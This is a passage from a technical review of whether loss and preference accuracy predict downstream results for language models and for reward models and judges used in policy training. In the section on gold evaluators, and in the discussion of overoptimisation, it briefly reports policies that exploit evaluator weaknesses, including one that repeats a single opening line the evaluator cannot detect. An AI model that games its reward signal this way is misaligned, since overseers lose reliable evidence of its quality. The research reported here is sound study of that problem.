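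The team chose the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance. The forecast also needed a fairly large model in the fit. When the team left out the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the error on the RedPajama average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. Small models are on the flat part of the curve, which is probably why they reveal so little about where it steepens. Training the models for the loss forecast took about 100 GPU-hours, compared with about 1,000 for the task forecast.

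Leaving loss out may work better. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted benchmark accuracy directly to training compute, using 130 training runs at Apple. With a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, they found that

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where C is compute and Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. They tested the fit on models with up to 6.7 times the compute of any model in it. Across 12 popular benchmarks, the average miss was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics problems. They argue that going through loss compounds the errors of two fits. Their results show that forecasts for single tasks can be useful, at least over a modest distance and with the same mix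 of training data.

### Models with equal loss

Loss might still show which of two models is better, even if nobody can forecast a task score. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to test whether models that reach the same loss in different ways also do equally well on tasks. They plotted task loss against text loss and changed one part of the training at a time. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had almost no effect on the curve. The tokenizer and the architecture had a small effect, even when they replaced a transformer with Mamba, a very different design. Changing the training text moved the curve a lot.

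The next table shows three Mamba models, each with 421 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. Text loss is averaged over five text collections, and task loss over five benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions) and HellaSwag.

| Training text | Text loss | Task loss | MMLU loss | HellaSwag loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |
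| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 3.23 |

The model trained on the Pile had the lowest text loss but a much higher task loss than the model trained on FineWeb-Edu. The first two models had almost the same text loss, yet their task losses were 0.87 apart. Replacing Mamba with a Llama model of nearly the same size, trained on the same text, changed the task loss by at most 0.16. Most of the gap between training texts came from MMLU. On HellaSwag, the C4 model did slightly better, so the best training text depends on the task.

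Task loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, which is not the same as accuracy. One Mamba model never beat chance on a set of hard science questions, but its task loss still followed the curve. In their 2026 work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues compared the accuracy of pre-norm and post-norm transformers. On several easy tasks, models of either design with the same loss were about equally accurate.

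### From pretraining loss to results after reinforcement learning

Chat assistants also go through reinforcement learning, which could weaken the link to pretraining loss. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained language models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of working through candidate moves, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The reward was 1 if every move matched the puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise. They fitted their law to 36 runs, which started from models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters and various amounts of pretraining:

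$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$$f(L) = a + b\,e^{-cL} \qquad\qquad g(N,T) = p + q\log_{10} T + r\log_{10} N$$

R is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, L the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The team set the reference compute $C_{\text{ref}}$ at 10²⁰ operations, so f is the predicted score after that much reinforcement learning, and g is the gain from each further tenfold increase in compute. Adding pretraining tokens raised g more than adding parameters did.

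With the published constants, lowering the pretraining loss by 9%, from 0.55 to 0.50, raises f from 14% to 24%. POLAR's size formula predicts about the same percentage fall in loss for a reward model ten times larger. The chess result shows that a small percentage change in a loss can come with a large change in results, but it doesn't show how such a fall would affect a reward model's results.

A steep curve also magnifies errors in the predicted loss. At a loss of 0.50, an error of 0.01 changes the predicted score by about 2.7 percentage points, and the team's formula for pretraining loss was typically off by 0.0097. The forecasts were therefore better when the team used the measured loss.

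| Runs left out of the fit | Pretraining loss | Typical error in the score, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One run at a time | Measured | 1.0 |
| One run at a time | Predicted | 1.9 |
| All runs at 20, 50 or 200 million parameters | Predicted | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| All runs at 680 million parameters | Predicted | 4.8 |

Only the last row tests a forecast for a model larger than those in the fit, and its error was about three times as large as for the other sizes. A real forecast might be less accurate, because the team seems to have used data from 1-billion-parameter models to fit the formula for pretraining loss even when it left out the 680-million-parameter runs.

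The law predicts the general level of a run's score better than it predicts how the score changes during the run. With predicted losses, the median R² for a single run was −0.86, so for at least half of the runs, a flat line at the run's own average score would have fitted better. However, a forecaster could not know that average in advance. Shen and colleagues also point out that R² becomes unstable when a run's score hardly changes, and they consider the absolute errors more informative.

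The fit covers puzzles with difficulty ratings from 1,600 to 2,400. On easier puzzles, rated 1,200 to 1,600, pretraining loss less reliably predicted how much a model gained from extra reinforcement learning. The larger models were already close to their best on those puzzles, so they gained little despite their low losses.

Still, this is one of the better results for loss-based forecasting. Pretraining loss was more closely related to scores after a lot of reinforcement learning than to scores before it. The team saw a similar pattern in mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model, using 14 checkpoints pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens.

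Shen and colleagues fine-tuned every model with the same recipe, and changing it could weaken the forecast. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that more passes through the same fine-tuning examples can raise a model's score before reinforcement learning but sometimes lower it afterwards. With more fine-tuning examples, Mistral models scored higher at both stages, while Qwen3 models scored much higher before reinforcement learning but about the same after it.

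### Eighteen tasks out of 46

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues. On 18 of them (39%), performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. The other 28 followed five different patterns.

On tasks with inverse scaling, models got worse as their loss fell. On nonmonotonic tasks, performance changed direction as loss fell. Performance on noisy tasks improved, but the results were so scattered that a fitted line predicted them poorly. Trendless tasks showed no clear relationship between loss and performance. On breakthrough tasks, performance followed an S-shaped curve, with little progress at first and then a rapid rise. Results from small models on the early part of such a curve give almost no indication of when the rise will come. A forecast that assumes steady improvement does worst on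 inverse tasks, where even the predicted direction is wrong.

CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, is in the nonmonotonic group. It was also one of the 17 tasks whose average was predictable, so an accurate forecast of an average doesn't mean that every task in it follows a predictable trend.

The choice of held-out text can reverse a comparison between models without changing any model's task score. The team compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, using loss on C4 and then loss on code in 100 programming languages. On CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, the RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the team used loss on C4, but the C4 models seemed better when it used loss on code. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve with loss on C4, but the C4 models looked much better with loss on code.

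A likely reason is that C4 contains mostly English prose, so models trained on it predict code badly. Their high loss on code moves their points along the horizontal axis, so they seem to do surprisingly well on English tasks for their loss. This makes C4 look like better training text, though only the text used to measure the loss has changed.

Trends also differed between laboratories. The team compared the 2024 results with those of DataDecide, a later project that trained models on some of the same text and tested them on ten of the same tasks. CommonsenseQA performance was nonmonotonic in the 2024 results but followed a clean scaling law in DataDecide's. The two projects used different prompts, model designs and numbers of answer choices. MMLU scores rose in both, but the curves differed in shape and noise. The team excluded another task, SIQA, because the evaluation software had listed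 incorrect answers as correct.

Some trends that appear to be missing do exist. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the DataDecide models showed no trend, but the 2024 models showed one. Lourie, Hu and Cho explain that the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal it. Part of the 61% could have a similar explanation, though they don't estimate how much. They also acknowledge that their results come from only two projects and that better methods may make forecasts more reliable. The models in the original 46-task collection had at most 6.9 billion parameters, so 39% is only a rough base rate for small models on a particular set of tasks.

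### Ranking models without forecasting their scores

The two sets of findings are compatible. Suppose that, for models trained on the same data, accuracy on a task depends only on loss. Any two of these models with the same loss will then have the same accuracy. But the relationship between loss and accuracy could have any shape, including a sudden jump, so results from small models are little help in predicting accuracy at losses those models haven't reached.

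Lourie and colleagues (2026) use this to justify comparing model designs by loss alone. If one design reaches every loss with half the compute that another needs, it also reaches every level of ability with half the compute, whatever those abilities are. The argument is only about the compute needed to reach a given loss. On a task with inverse scaling, the model with the lower loss would still score lower.

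They limit the argument to models trained on the same data. Changing the data breaks the link between loss and ability, and they conclude that small experiments are then of limited use for predicting large-scale results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and *LLMs on the Line* therefore agree on the main point, though the first emphasises how often forecasts fail and the second how well loss predicts ability when the data stay the same.

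Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, show that the link between loss and benchmark scores can be weak across models with different training. They ranked 18 reasoning models from six families, with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks. The rank correlation between loss on ordinary web text and benchmark scores averaged only 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order. The models also differed in their post-training, which may have changed their loss on web text in ways unrelated to reasoning ability.

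Measuring loss on more relevant text didn't fully fix this. A loss measured on expert solutions, with more weight on tokens to which an expert model gave high probability, had an average correlation of 0.33. Patel and colleagues reached 0.81 by combining 80 measures of how each model predicts expert solutions, such as how often the solution's next token is among the model's five most likely predictions. They learned how to weight these measures from scores on other benchmarks, so their method needs some benchmark scores first.

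### Where the comparison with reward models breaks down

To rank reward models by loss in the way that Lourie and colleagues rank language models, a developer would have to train them on the same preference pairs and start from language models pretrained on the same kind of text. More data of the same kind should be fine, because checkpoints with different amounts of training fell on the same curve in the experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. The problem is new kinds of data, which successive reward models usually have. A developer who builds a larger reward model will often start from a newer language model and add labels on responses from newer policies.

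If the test pairs change too, even the losses are no longer comparable. Bai and colleagues found that replies from a better assistant are harder to tell apart. A new reward model tested on such replies could therefore have a higher loss than its predecessor even if it is the better model.

The POLAR experiments show a dependence on data similar to that seen in language models, although their preference test measured accuracy rather than loss. Skipping the pretraining stage barely changed accuracy on that test but led to a worse policy, so the test did not detect a difference that came from the training data.

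A reward model's measured loss depends on the choice of test pairs, much as a language model's depends on the choice of held-out text. WorldPM's losses fell on tests involving flawed answers but levelled off or rose on tests of opinion, so a developer could make the same reward models look better or worse by changing the pairs. Preference labels also partly record taste, whereas language-model benchmarks have answers that most people would accept as correct.

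The BoolQ results also illustrate the risk of wrongly concluding that loss doesn't matter. The two released POLAR models have predicted losses only about 0.02 apart, so if policies trained with them were equally good, that would be weak evidence that loss doesn't matter. A fair test needs reward models with widely different losses and enough training runs to separate a trend from noise.

The most important difference is that a language model's loss is used to predict that same model's benchmark performance, while a reward model's loss is used to predict the behaviour of another model, which can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In the chess experiments, the reward checked moves against a known solution, so there were no mistakes to exploit. The chess law therefore supports using a policy's own pretraining loss to predict how well it will learn from an exact reward, but it provides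 no evidence about how a learned reward model's loss affects the policy.

Reward models have an advantage here because even small ones usually rank ordinary pairs better than chance, whereas small language models score near chance on many benchmarks until they reach a certain size. Sudden breakthroughs may therefore be less common in reward models, but they do happen, as in Bai and colleagues' tests on summaries and between the two smallest Kev judges.

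A starting estimate of 39% is probably generous for a claim that a lower reward-model loss will improve a particular quality of a policy, such as honesty. The language-model forecasts didn't involve training a second model, and they still failed on most individual tasks. A claim about an average over many benchmarks deserves more confidence, though the average could rise while honesty gets worse. Loss is most useful for choosing between two reward-model designs when everything else, including the data, stays the same.

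Developers could test whether reward models with equal loss are equally useful. They would train reward models of several sizes on the same pairs, save each one when it reached the same loss on the same test set, and use each to train a copy of the same policy. If the policies were equally good, loss would be a sound basis for comparing reward models trained on those pairs. If the larger reward models consistently produced better policies, their size would be providing a benefit that a curve fitted to the loss doesn't measure.

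## Testing judges by the policies they train

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues published an experiment close to the one just described. They trained judges of five sizes, measured how accurately each one ranked a fixed set of story pairs, and then used the judges to train policies that write stories. They report the judges' accuracy rather than their loss, so the study bears on the last step of the inference, from judge accuracy to policy quality. They measured policy quality using a larger model trained on Reddit votes.

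### From Reddit votes to trained policies

The votes come from *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), which pairs stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt. Fein and colleagues kept only stories with at least 10 upvotes and pairs whose votes differed by at least 25%. The higher-voted story also had to appear later, so that it hadn't had more time to collect votes. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

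Raychev and colleagues made a gold evaluator by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 21,000 of these pairs to name the better story without reasoning first. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. The team then had it label about 22,000 pairs and used those labels to train Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges learned to imitate the gold evaluator's verdict through supervised fine-tuning. Thinking judges learned through GRPO, which made a judge's written reasoning more likely when it ended in that verdict.

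The judges then trained Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by online DPO, much as in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). At each update, the policy writes two stories and learns from the judge's choice between them. The updated policy writes the next pair, so the judge has to rank stories that keep moving away from the human-written ones it was trained on.

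Each run lasted about 460 updates. Every 10 updates, the team saved a snapshot of the policy's stories, and the gold evaluator's comparisons between snapshots gave each one an Elo rating. A policy rated $d$ points above another should win a comparison with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time.

The team also meant to reward thinking judges for picking the same story when the order of the two was swapped, but this bonus had no effect. It doubled the reward for every correct verdict in a group, and GRPO then divided the rewards by their standard deviation, which had also doubled.

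### More accurate judges, lower-rated policies

The thinking judges agreed with the gold evaluator's labels more often than the answer-only judges did at all five sizes. But when judges of the same size trained the same starting policy, the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight comparisons.

| Policy | Judge | Peak gap in Elo, answer-only minus thinking | 95% interval |
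|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The mean gap is 126 Elo, which corresponds to a win rate of about 67% for the answer-only judge's policy under the gold evaluator. Averaging each run's five best snapshots gives a mean gap of 107 and the same winner in every setting. Policies trained with thinking judges also declined more after their peak, losing 130 Elo by the end of the run compared with 60 for policies trained with answer-only judges, so the final gap was close to 200.

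Five of the eight intervals exclude zero. The team calculated them by resampling the recorded comparisons between stories 200 times and refitting the ratings. The intervals therefore account for chance variation in the comparisons but not in training, and each setting had only one run per format. The eight settings are also not fully independent, because the same two 4B judges trained four of the policies. If the 4B thinking judge was an unusually poor trainer, that would affect half the table.

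Ratings can also change a lot between neighbouring snapshots. In a separate comparison of trained and off-the-shelf 4B judges, one policy gained 128 Elo between updates 450 and 460 while another lost 76. These swings are about as large as the mean gap, so the average of five snapshots is a safer measure than a single peak.

Large gains in accuracy did go with better policies. Training raised the 4B thinking judge's accuracy from about 60% to 83%, and the peak rating of the policy trained with it rose from 542 to 803. With the answer-only judge, the policy's peak rating rose even more, from 476 to 961. The team fitted these ratings separately, so they aren't comparable with ratings from the main experiment. Accuracy therefore distinguished trained judges from untrained ones, but it was a misleading guide to choosing between two trained judges.

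One possible reason is that accuracy counts every mistake equally, while some mistakes change a policy more than others. Let Δ be the policy's log-probability margin for the better story over the worse one, minus the original policy's margin. Raychev and colleagues show that a wrong verdict changes the gradient of the DPO loss by β∇Δ, where β is a constant the developer sets and ∇Δ differs from pair to pair. The judge also affects which pairs the policy learns from, because it compares each pair in both orders and training skips the pair if the two verdicts cancel out. The team didn't measure how much either effect contributed.

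### Choosing a checkpoint

The most accurate version of a judge may not train the best policy either. Versions of one 4B thinking judge, saved at seven points in its training, were each used to train a policy.

| GRPO steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.7% | 61.5% | 64.5% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

The version saved after 250 steps trained a better policy than the one saved after 300, despite being 3.1 points less accurate. The difference in accuracy is probably real, since its standard error is 1.0 point if the two versions disagree on 10% of about 1,000 shared test pairs. The difference between the policies is less certain, because it comes from one judge's training history and has no published confidence interval. These policies also trained on 40,000 prompts, compared with 90,000 in the main experiment.

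The result gives developers a reason to keep several late checkpoints of a judge and test each one in a short policy-training run before choosing. It doesn't show that they should stop training at 79% accuracy.

Developers also have to choose when to stop training the policy. Raychev and colleagues used the gold evaluator to find each run's best snapshots, but a developer without one can't do this. The training judge's own ratings are a poor substitute because they can be higher for a much worse policy. In the run with the trained 4B thinking judge, the judge's rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between updates 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

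The best stopping point varied by policy. With the 4B thinking judge, the 8B policy peaked at around update 130, the 4B policy at around update 320, and the two smaller policies near the end of the run.

### What a larger judge added

The study used judges of five sizes to train the same 4B policy, and the larger judges generally trained it better. This kind of evidence is missing for POLAR, whose developers published policy results for only two sizes of reward model. The table shows the average gold rating of the five best snapshots for the larger settings.

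| Policy | Judge | Answer-only | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1,467 | about 1,326 |
| 4B | 8B | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1,630 | 1,437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1,645 | 1,402 |

Answer-only judges kept getting better as trainers as they grew, even at two or three times the policy's size. Among thinking judges, the 8B model slightly beat the 14B model, by 51 points on this measure and 56 at the peak. The best split of parameters between policy and judge also depended on the judge's format. An 8B policy with a 4B judge beat a 4B policy with an 8B judge when the judges were answer-only, but the reverse was true for thinking judges.

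To summarise the effect of size, the team fitted a formula to all 16 runs, eight with each format. It amounts to a separate line for each format,

$$\text{Elo} = a + b\log_2 P + c\log_2 J$$

where P is the size of the policy and J the size of the judge. For the five-snapshot averages, doubling the judge's size adds 136 Elo with answer-only judges and 116 with thinking judges. Doubling the policy's size adds 176 and 119. The gain of 136 means that the gold evaluator would prefer the policy trained by the larger judge about 69% of the time. The R² is 95.2%.

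Raychev and colleagues describe the slopes as summaries of their grid, "not predicted causal gains from a new doubling". They chose the formula after seeing the results, fitted it to single runs, and held out no settings to test it. They also used the gold evaluator to pick the snapshots whose ratings went into the fit.

The team varied the policy's size only with 4B judges and the judge's size only with 4B policies, so no run combines a larger judge with a larger policy. The formula assumes that the two gains add up. It also has three constants for every eight runs, which helps it fit closely. Correcting for the number of constants lowers the R² to about 93%.

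Even within the grid, the formula can be wrong about the next step up in size. From 8 to 14 billion parameters, it predicts a gain of 93 Elo for thinking judges, but the rating fell by 51. For answer-only judges, it predicts a gain of 110 over the same step, close to the actual 117, but its prediction for the step from 4 to 8 billion is 90 Elo too high.

The gains are also likely to level off, because the judges are learning to reproduce the verdicts of a 32B evaluator. Once a judge does this almost perfectly, a larger one can improve very little. The formula has no such limit, so it could greatly overstate the benefit of a 70B judge in this experiment.

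### Reasoning, or the way judges learn to reason

The answer-only and thinking judges differed in training method as well as format, so the study can't show that reasoning itself made judges worse for training policies. Training answer-only judges with GRPO would help separate the effect of reasoning from that of the training method.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before scoring a response from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges on its scores, then used those judges to train policies on a broad mix of instructions. In the agreement figures below, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

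| Judge | Agreement with the gold evaluator | Policy's gold score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 4B thinking, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | Rises to a high level |
| 4B thinking, GRPO only | 85.1 | Fails to reach a high level |
| 14B answer-only | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B answer-only, with criteria written by the gold evaluator | 89.7 | Fails to reach a high level |

The successful 4B judge had first learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning. Without that stage, a judge with nearly the same agreement failed as a trainer, and so did two larger judges with higher agreement. However, the high gold scores were misleading because the policies had learned to exploit the evaluator's weaknesses.

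The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. The thinking judges of Raychev and colleagues learned by GRPO alone, like the thinking judges that failed in the other study. Their gold evaluator writes no reasoning for them to imitate. When the team trained a 4B judge to imitate the reasoning of an off-the-shelf Qwen3-32B, it reached 64.7% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for GRPO. Imitation also did worse in Fein and colleagues' work on Reddit votes, where the best judges reached 78% accuracy without reasoning and 72% after learning to imitate reasoning written by GPT-4.1.

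Liu and colleagues' results also support the finding about size. Policies trained with larger answer-only judges generally peaked higher and declined later, though all of them had declined badly by the end.

### How far to trust the gold evaluator

In both studies, the judges that trained the highest-rated policies reached their verdicts in the same way as the gold evaluator. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected their ranking. Their gold evaluator and answer-only judges all started as Qwen3 models and learned to answer without reasoning. On unfamiliar stories, all of them might revert to preferences from their original training, and the gold evaluator would then favour policies that satisfied those shared preferences. The researchers suggest checking whether, as the policies' stories change, the gold evaluator agrees more with the Qwen3 model it was trained from.

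A different judge, Qwen3-235B, compared stories from the best snapshots in two settings, using 40 prompts per setting. It preferred the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%). The 95% interval is 42% to 63%, so the result doesn't establish which policy was better.

The result is more informative about the size of the gap. The peak gaps in these two settings were 135 and 269 Elo, which imply that the answer-only judge's policy should win about 69% and 82% of comparisons, or about 60 of the 80 overall. The upper end of the interval is well below that. Some of the shortfall could be noise, since Qwen3-235B judged each pair in only one order. Its instructions were also different and included originality among the criteria. Still, the large advantage in the gold ratings seems to depend heavily on the choice of evaluator. Qwen3-235B is also an answer-only judge from the same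 model family, so a more independent judge might disagree further.

A policy can also earn high gold ratings while repeating itself. When a 4B policy was trained with a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of its stories at its peak had the same opening line. Anyone who asked for several stories would notice the repetition, but the gold evaluator can't detect it because it compares stories for one prompt at a time.

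No people rated the policies' stories in the study. The nearest human evidence comes from Fein and colleagues, who tested a reward model trained on the same kind of votes. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write dozens of stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked crowdworkers to compare the stories the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. The crowdworkers chose the highest-scoring story only 56.4% of the time, although the reward model agreed with Reddit votes on 78% of pairs of human-written stories. Disagreement among readers accounts for some of the drop, but choosing between the top and bottom stories should have been relatively easy. The gold evaluator agreed with Reddit votes about as often as this reward model did, so its ratings of model-written stories deserve similar caution.

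The votes are also an imperfect measure of good writing. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) note in the *LitBench* preprint that people upvote partly for social reasons and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

The trained judges in the October study worked only on creative writing, where readers can reasonably disagree, but better judges don't always train better policies in other domains either. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this in medical and scientific question answering, where judges often trained better policies when they gave the verdict before the critique. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used two judges with almost equal benchmark accuracy to train the same policy. The policy's average score across science, coding, instruction following and general tasks kept improving with one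 judge and collapsed with the other.

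## Judging why accuracy is not enough

Raychev and colleagues' thinking judges were more accurate than their answer-only judges but usually produced worse policies. POLAR's pretraining stage improved policies while barely changing preference accuracy. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, and the pairs may be very different from what the policy writes.

### Why small gaps slow training

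Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training can be extremely slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model. Their theory covers policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. In these methods, the size of each update depends on how far a response's score is from the policy's current average. If the reward model gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write, the policy hardly changes.

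Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance. For a prompt x, it is

$$\text{Var} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

where y and y′ are two responses that the policy writes independently. Unlike accuracy, it depends on the sizes of these differences and not on their signs.

Suppose a policy gives one of three answers to a prompt with equal probability, and a developer can choose between two reward models.

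| Response | True quality | Narrow model's score | Wide model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.0 |

The narrow model ranks all three pairs correctly. The wide model wrongly ranks B above A, so its accuracy is 67%. But the reward variance is 0.19 with the wide model and only 0.00007 with the narrow one.

Let the policy have one adjustable number (a logit) for each response, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these numbers. A simple policy-gradient update adds π(y)(r(y) − r̄) to the number for response y, where π(y) is its probability and r̄ is the average score. The average true quality q̄ then changes at a rate of

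$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(q(y) - \bar q\big)\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

At the start, this is 0.044 per update with the wide model and 0.0011 with the narrow one, so the less accurate model improves the policy 40 times as fast.

With the wide model, average quality rises from 0.50 to 0.61 in six updates, mainly because the policy stops giving answer C. The same rise takes about 100 updates with the narrow model. But the wide model scores B above A, so its policy gradually converges on B and average quality falls back towards 0.50. The narrow model's policy is ahead after about 30 updates and keeps improving towards 1.0. Which reward model is better therefore depends on when training stops, and developers often stop after a few passes through the prompts.

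In this example, the loss is a better guide to early progress than accuracy. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.69 for the narrow model, about the same as guessing, and 0.49 for the wide one. A fall in loss can therefore reflect wider reward gaps, which speed up training if the gaps also widen on the policy's own responses.

Razin and colleagues' first theorem applies to any language model that generates text one token at a time. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where V is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. Reducing V by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold, and the actual time may be much longer. The bound applies to gains in true quality as well as in the reward model's score.

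A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes progress arbitrarily slow, while some almost completely inaccurate one makes it fast. The inaccurate model does this by scoring one good response much higher than all the others. The proof assumes exact gradients and a separate adjustable number for every possible response, as in the example. It also shows only that such reward models exist, with slow and fast ones at almost any level of accuracy.

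### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Multiplying the narrow model's scores by 50 would fix its low variance, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing their variances. Rescaling doesn't help if most of a reward model's range covers responses that the policy never generates.

Two hypothetical reward models both rank responses A, B and C in the correct order. The first scores them 1.0, 0.02 and 0, and the second scores them 1.0, 0.98 and 0, so both have perfect accuracy and the same range. For a policy that writes A and B equally often, the reward variance is 0.24 with the first model and 0.0001 with the second. For a weaker policy that writes B and C equally often, these figures are reversed, so a single leaderboard isn't enough to determine which model is the better choice.

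GRPO reduces the problem by dividing by the scores' standard deviation, which stretches even tiny gaps to a standard size. This would remove most of the narrow model's disadvantage, but it can't separate answers with identical scores, and it magnifies random differences along with real ones. The theorems don't include this step, though Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold in experiments with GRPO.

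They also trained several policies with four public reward models, whose scores on the RewardBench accuracy benchmark ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed between policies. The model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every policy, and the reward it assigned rose the most during training. But it was too inaccurate to produce the highest true reward, so high reward variance isn't sufficient either.

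### Separating variance from accuracy

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold evaluator and trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the gold evaluator's scores without changing their order.

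| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold evaluator, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold evaluator | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

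After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. During the first couple of passes, training with an imperfect reward model raised true reward more than training with the gold evaluator, but policies trained with imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner.

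The negative correlations come from six reward models, one of which the team designed to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful. Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the other five models identically, so comparing those models can't show which matters more. The evidence that variance itself matters comes from the compressed model and the gold evaluator.

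The five trained models show the danger of testing on other models' responses. The one with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern of accuracy trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation.

### Where accuracy does predict policy quality

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a positive link in a larger set of comparisons. They trained ten reward models after randomly flipping different shares of the preference labels, then used each one in turn as the gold evaluator for the other nine. For each of the 90 combinations, they measured how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

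$$\frac{\text{gold score after training with the other reward model} - \text{starting gold score}}{\text{gold score after training with the gold evaluator} - \text{starting gold score}}$$

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard policy-gradient algorithm. Wen and colleagues call the link weak because equally accurate reward models could lead to quite different policies, although many researchers would call 0.61 moderate. The 90 combinations all come from the same ten reward models, so they amount to far fewer than 90 independent tests.

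A simple model explains why accuracy should help. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. If accuracy is a, then a rise in score brings, on average, a rise in true quality that is

$$s = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

times as large. At 75% accuracy, half of the gain in score is real, and at 80% about 65% is. Wen and colleagues studied this relationship numerically and found best-of-N results that lay well away from it. With one gold evaluator, true scores hardly fell as selection became stronger, but with another they fell for nearly all the reward models, including some of similar accuracy. The errors of real reward models are evidently not just independent noise.

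How developers measure accuracy also affects what it predicts. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics but only 0.15 with PPO results. Replacing test prompts with new ones from the same category weakened the correlation with PPO results further. Accuracy best predicted PPO results when the test pairs compared a top-ranked response with a middling one, and best predicted best-of-N results when they compared a middling response with a poor one. Wen and colleagues think this is because PPO optimizes the policy further, so it matters more whether the reward model can tell good responses apart. Calibration error predicted almost nothing, with a correlation of 0.06 with PPO results.

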